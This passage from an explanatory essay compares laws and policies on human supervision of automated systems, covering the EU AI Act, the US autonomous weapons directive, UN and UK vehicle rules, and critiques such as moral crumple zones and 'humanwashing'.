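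None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed them. For uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, they will apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

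The Omnibus also softened companies' general duty to train staff, from ensuring that staff know enough about AI to taking measures to support that knowledge.

Penalties under the Act apply to "operators", which covers providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, but not the person at the controls. The person monitoring the pumping station would therefore not be fined under the Act for missing a fault, though her employer could still discipline her and national criminal law could still apply.

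### Weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is internal policy rather than a statute. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must show the weapon's status and make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from them.

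The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither the original 2012 directive nor its 2023 revision explains what "appropriate levels" means. Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticised the department for not resolving the directive's ambiguities. Some flexibility makes sense, since no single level of judgment would suit both planning a strike and intercepting a missile that arrives within a minute. But without a clearer standard, critics and investigators can hardly show that a particular weapon allows too little judgment.

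The directive requires most new autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. Patriot's automatic mode has a similar purpose. The exemption therefore covers weapons whose supervisors have very little time to intervene.

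These weapons must still meet the directive's rules on testing, training and controls. By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must also be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. To do so, the crew that fired on the F/A-18 would have had to recognise the mistake and abort the missile in flight.

People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Under the department's ethical principles, its personnel remain responsible for how they use AI. The directive does not specify how much blame an operator should bear if the display was misleading.

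### Cars and their remote staff

The AI Act leaves cars largely to the rules for approving new vehicles. Many countries, though not the United States, base those rules on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, covers cars at SAE level 2. The driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the driving. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if they are not, and come to a stop if they do not respond.

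UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, covers cars at SAE level 3, whose drivers may stop watching the road. The car must check that the driver is still available, for example by detecting blinks or head movements, and signal the driver to take over when it can no longer continue. After the signal, it normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, and it must handle emergencies in the meantime.

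Most drivers can respond within ten seconds, but they may not regain full control in that time. Drivers in the simulator study by Merat and colleagues needed much longer to steer steadily again.

The UN regulations leave prosecution and compensation to national law. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers both. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that needs a level 9 supervisor therefore cannot qualify as self-driving, and the person behind the wheel keeps a driver's ordinary responsibilities.

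In a car that does qualify, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". They must be ready to take over when the car signals them to, but they are not criminally liable for how it drove before that. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. The car must give enough warning and respond safely if the user does nothing. A user who ignores the signal loses their immunity once the time to take over has run out. Insurers compensate victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has said it aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

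The British Act provides for licensed operators, companies that must detect and deal with problems during journeys with no user-in-charge. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving instead gives duties to an individual, the technical supervisor. This person must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously. The German supervisor's job therefore resembles that of Waymo's remote staff, who answer requests from cars.

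From July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 requires companies with driverless cars to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, and to equip the cars so that emergency workers nearby can speak to a remote human operator. Such a line is useful only if enough people answer it, as the queue on Waymo's line during the San Francisco power cut showed.

| Rules | Who monitors | What the person must be able to do | Who answers for a failure |
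|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People chosen by the deployer | Understand, override and stop the system | Mainly the provider and the deployer |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders | Exercise "appropriate" judgment and switch functions off | Military personnel |
| UN Regulation 171 | The driver, whom the car also monitors | Intervene at any moment | Usually the driver, under national law |
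| UN Regulation 157 | The car | Take over on request | National law decides |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The car | Take over on request | The company until the handover, then the user-in-charge |

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor can have every power in this table and still miss a fault. Gaube and colleagues, who come from fields including psychology, computer science and law, list five preconditions for effective oversight. Three concern monitoring:

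- **Available information.** The signs of a problem must reach the overseer in time.
- **Detection.** The overseer must notice those signs among everything else on the display.
- **Interpretation.** The overseer must correctly judge how likely and how serious the problem is.

The other two concern intervention:

- **Capability.** The overseer needs authority, skill, situation awareness and the willingness to act, as well as coordination with anyone who shares the job.
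- **Feasibility.** An action that addresses the risk must exist, and the overseer must be able to carry it out with the time and effort available.

At the pumping station, the inflow meter supplies the information. The operator has to notice its reading and realise that the level sensor is stuck. She then needs the authority and knowledge to start another pump, and enough time for the pump to lower the water. If each of these five preconditions held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time. The pump hall can still flood if a law secures only four of them.

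| Precondition | EU AI Act | US Directive 3000.09 | UN Regulation 171 | UN Regulation 157 and UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available information | Required in general terms | Feedback on the weapon's status | The car's status, but not its undetected mistakes | A takeover request |
| Detection | Design must enable it | Training and realistic tests | Checks on the driver's engagement | Mostly left to the car |
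| Interpretation | Required | Controls that trained operators can understand | Information about the system's limits | Needed once the car asks |
| Capability | Competence, training, authority and support | Training and procedures | Mostly left to driver licensing | Availability, plus driver licensing |
| Feasibility | A safe stop, with no minimum time | Ability to end an engagement in time, with no figure | No minimum time before a hazard | Normally ten seconds (UN) or enough warning (UK) |

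The largest gap is that none of these texts sets a minimum share of faults that the supervisor must detect. UN Regulation 171 comes closest, since the car measures signs of attention, but a driver can look at the road and still miss a hazard. The US directive's realistic tests could measure how many errors operators catch, if testers chose to include that.

The other gap is that rules require a warning period only for cars that do their own monitoring. A level 9 supervisor has to detect the problem without help, and no rule ensures that enough time will remain to respond. Such a guarantee would be difficult to write for hazards that a car fails to recognise, but a regulator could still require the manufacturer to show how often its drivers notice them in time.

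The rules cover capability better, but they concentrate on training and authority. They barely address whether an overseer gets regular practice or has a manager who rewards quick approvals. Regulators could read the "necessary support" in Article 26 to include protection from such pressure.

Gaube and colleagues also point out that oversight need not happen in real time. A developer who studies weeks of results may find a pattern that no one could see in a single decision. Article 26's duty to monitor and suspend a system fits this slower kind of oversight, which is more likely to work where mistakes are reversible. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This helped reveal unclear responsibilities, but it did not test whether meeting the preconditions leads people to catch more errors.

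### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, examined 41 policies and found that they assign people a task that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. He argues that the promise of human oversight still reassures the agency and the public. An agency can then adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject, and blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green warns that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

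Suppose an algorithm would wrongly reject 100 of every 10,000 benefit claims, and an agency will accept no more than 30 wrongful rejections. The agency would reject the algorithm without human oversight, but approves it because it expects caseworkers to catch 80 of the errors. If they catch only 10, 90 people are wrongly denied benefits.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency goes ahead.

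For the pumping station, the evidence could come from test faults. If the operator had to catch at least 90 per cent of stuck sensors, catching 29 realistic test faults in a row would demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence, because someone with a lower detection rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so. A 99 per cent standard would require catching 299 in a row. Tests of this size are feasible for a known fault, but nobody could run one for every way an AI agent might go wrong.

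Demanding evidence can also do harm. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers it would replace, a long delay hurts the people those caseworkers misjudge. A limited trial could reduce this harm by showing how well the overseers perform before the agency commits to the algorithm.

Wilson and colleagues support Green's doubts with a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do worse in decision tasks and where the AI outperformed the person, but better where the AI did not. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can fall short of the AI alone and still beat the person alone. Still, the review suggests that a human check may add less as AI improves, and could even introduce errors.

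### Accountability without accuracy

People may have good reasons to want a human in authority even if that person does not make decisions more accurate. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to an official who can change the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to obtain human intervention in certain fully automated decisions and to contest them.

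This is a strong reply to Green where decisions are reversible, and it also makes errors easier to detect. A caseworker who skims 10,000 decisions may overlook most of the errors, but a claimant who knows that her income is wrong can point to it. The official then has to examine one disputed case instead of finding it among thousands. The claimant must still know about the decision and have the means to challenge it, and the crew of a Tornado or a pedestrian cannot appeal in time.

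Human authority can also make it clearer who is responsible. Liu and Xu argue that if people can prove they met reasonable duties of control, there is a clear basis for deciding who should answer for a failure, but that responsibility becomes unclear if people give up control completely. They draw on a philosophical account in which responsibility depends on control, particularly the capacity to respond to reasons for acting differently. The argument therefore justifies holding a supervisor responsible only for what she could have noticed and changed, not naming a supervisor merely so that someone can take the blame.

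The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described that danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases was the crash of Air France 447.

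The Tempe prosecution only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone, because the operator could have watched the road instead of her phone. A fair division of blame would have reflected what she and Uber could each have prevented. The officer in the F/A-18 case fits the description better, at least on Hawley's account.

Of these laws, Britain's protection for the user-in-charge responds most directly to Elish, because it moves responsibility for the driving to a company. It does not help the driver of an SAE level 2 car, who remains responsible even though the system may make mistakes without warning.

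### Humanwashing

Companies can also use a supervisor's presence to make a system look safer than it is. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" implies safety without specifying what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening makes any difference.

The law can give companies a reason to add a human supervisor in name only. The GDPR's protections apply to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company may try to avoid them by adding a person who approves everything. Baum and Laux note that the EU's highest court has made this harder by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, even though a lender acts on the score afterwards. They also argue that Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the GDPR, because it requires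 effective oversight and not merely a person's involvement. Wilson and colleagues give another example, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. The European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

Wilson and colleagues also object to the metaphor of a person "in the loop". In Sheridan's remote arms, sensors send information to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors, so a person can join a real control loop. An algorithm that scores loan applications has no such return path. A person "in the loop" may then only receive information, like someone copied into an email, while readers assume that the person has control.

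The objection is convincing for loan decisions but weaker for pumps and cars, which do have control loops. Baum and Laux's test also gives the phrases a precise meaning, so the metaphor can be fixed. *Humanwashing* is an argument and does not measure how often companies mislead people in this way. Its most useful advice is to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. By Baum and Laux's definition, Uber could truthfully have said its test car had a human on the loop, but that description would not have revealed that the car would alert its operator too late for her to prevent a crash.
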